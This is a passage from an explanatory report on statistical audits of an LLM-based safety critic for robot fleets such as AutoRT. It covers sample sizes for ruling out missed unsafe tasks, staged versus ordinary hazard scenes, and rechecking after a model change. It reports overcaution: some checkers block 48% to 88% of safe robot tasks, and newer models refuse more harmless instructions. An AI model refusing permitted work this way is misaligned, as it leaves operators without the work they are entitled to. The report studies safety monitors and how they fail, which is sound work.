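Sampling accepted and rejected tasks separately is efficient because rejections are scarce. Only 45 of the 259 tasks labelled in AutoRT's audit were rejections. Developers need about 100 labelled rejections to estimate the share of rejected tasks that were acceptable to within 10 percentage points, and about 380 to estimate it to within 5. To break the results down by rule, they need roughly 100 rejections for each rule.

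Taking only one task from each scene avoids most of the clustering that made AutoRT's intervals too narrow. Language models could do some of the labelling if people check a sample of their labels. Nakao and Takemoto used GPT-5.4 to grade responses, then checked 45 of its harmfulness grades by hand and found them broadly consistent with their own. Even if a check of 45 labels finds no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 7%.

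### How many tasks does it take to rule out misses?

Showing that misses are rare takes far more labels. If a share *p* of accepted tasks is unacceptable, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of finding no misses in *n* accepted tasks falls to 5% when the miss rate *p* is about 3/*n*. An audit that finds none therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.1%, an operator must label about 3,000 accepted tasks and find no misses. If the audit finds any, the operator must label more tasks to show the same rate.

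| Rate to rule out | Tasks needed if no misses | If one miss | If two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

At 30 seconds per label, one person could label 3,000 tasks in about 25 hours, which is feasible for a large fleet. An audit can't easily confirm a limit as low as 1 in 10,000, because that would require labeling 30,000 tasks, which would take about 250 hours.

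Small tests provide little evidence about how a safety check behaves. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested each version of a safety check for a robot arm on 15 hazardous decisions. According to the paper, a result of 0 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to AutoRT's results outside teleoperation. The number of proposals each prompt requests suggests that the critic accepted about 120 to 160 tasks generated for the scripted routine or RT-2. None was unacceptable, but the true rate of unacceptable tasks could still be as high as about 2%. Over AutoRT's 74,000 autonomous episodes, that would be up to 1,500 tasks, although many of them might be impossible rather than dangerous.

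### Why staged hazards can't measure everyday yield

The figures in the table apply to the share of accepted tasks that are unacceptable. Recall, the share of unacceptable tasks that the critic rejects, is harder to measure in ordinary scenes because unacceptable tasks are uncommon. To show that a critic misses fewer than 0.1% of them, an operator needs 3,000 unacceptable tasks. If 12% of proposals are unacceptable, as in AutoRT, the operator must label about 25,000 ordinary proposals to find that many.

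Staging hazards is much quicker than waiting for them to appear in ordinary scenes. AutoRT's five staged scenes produced 92 unacceptable tasks among 149 proposals, compared with 31 among 259 in ordinary scenes. Staging also lets an operator test the critic on dangers that a fleet should almost never meet, such as a hand beside a knife.

But staged scenes contain an artificial mix of tasks. The acceptable tasks in them often involve something that looks dangerous, so the false-rejection rate doesn't carry over to ordinary scenes, such as a desk with a cup and a sponge. The yield doesn't carry over either, because the tester decides how many hazards to include.

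A critic's recall on deliberately unsafe tasks may not predict its recall in ordinary scenes. AutoRT's critic caught 94% of the unacceptable tasks from a prompt designed to produce unsafe ones, but only 55% of the unacceptable tasks in ordinary scenes, where the problems were probably less blatant.

Perfect recall can also coexist with very different yields. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) tested checkers on 100 unsafe robot tasks and 83 safe ones. Three of them blocked all 100 unsafe tasks. The published counts imply that they also blocked these shares of the safe tasks:

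| Checker | Unsafe tasks blocked | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, the paper's own system | 100 of 100 | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 40 of 83 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 of 100 | 73 of 83 (88%) |

A test with only unsafe tasks would have rated all three equally good. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* avoids this problem by putting a safe alternative in every hazardous scene, so each scene also has a matching harmless instruction.

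A low count of violations can mislead in the same way. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a safety layer removed at least 98% of the violations that deliberate probes caused on five single-arm tasks, largely because the robot barely moved. *LEASH* (2026) addresses this in its robot safety test by labelling outcomes as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. Developers could use these labels on a robot fleet to check whether a critic prevents harm without leaving the robots idle.

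### After a model change

Switching a critic to a new model can change its strictness even if the rules stay the same. In Nakao and Takemoto's tests, newer models generally carried out fewer harmful instructions, but some also refused more harmless ones. An upgrade that improves safety therefore may not improve the yield.

Replaying logged tasks is an easy first check. AutoRT's critic reads only text, so an operator can run thousands of old proposals through a new model without moving a robot, then focus on the tasks whose verdicts change. Suppose that, among 1,000 acceptable tasks, the new model rejects 30 that the old one accepted and accepts 10 that the old one rejected. The false-rejection rate has risen by two percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

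Replaying logged tasks isn't enough when the task proposer changes, because the new proposer will suggest tasks that aren't in the log. The critic's rejection precision can also change with the proposer, as it did when AutoRT's proposer received the constitution.
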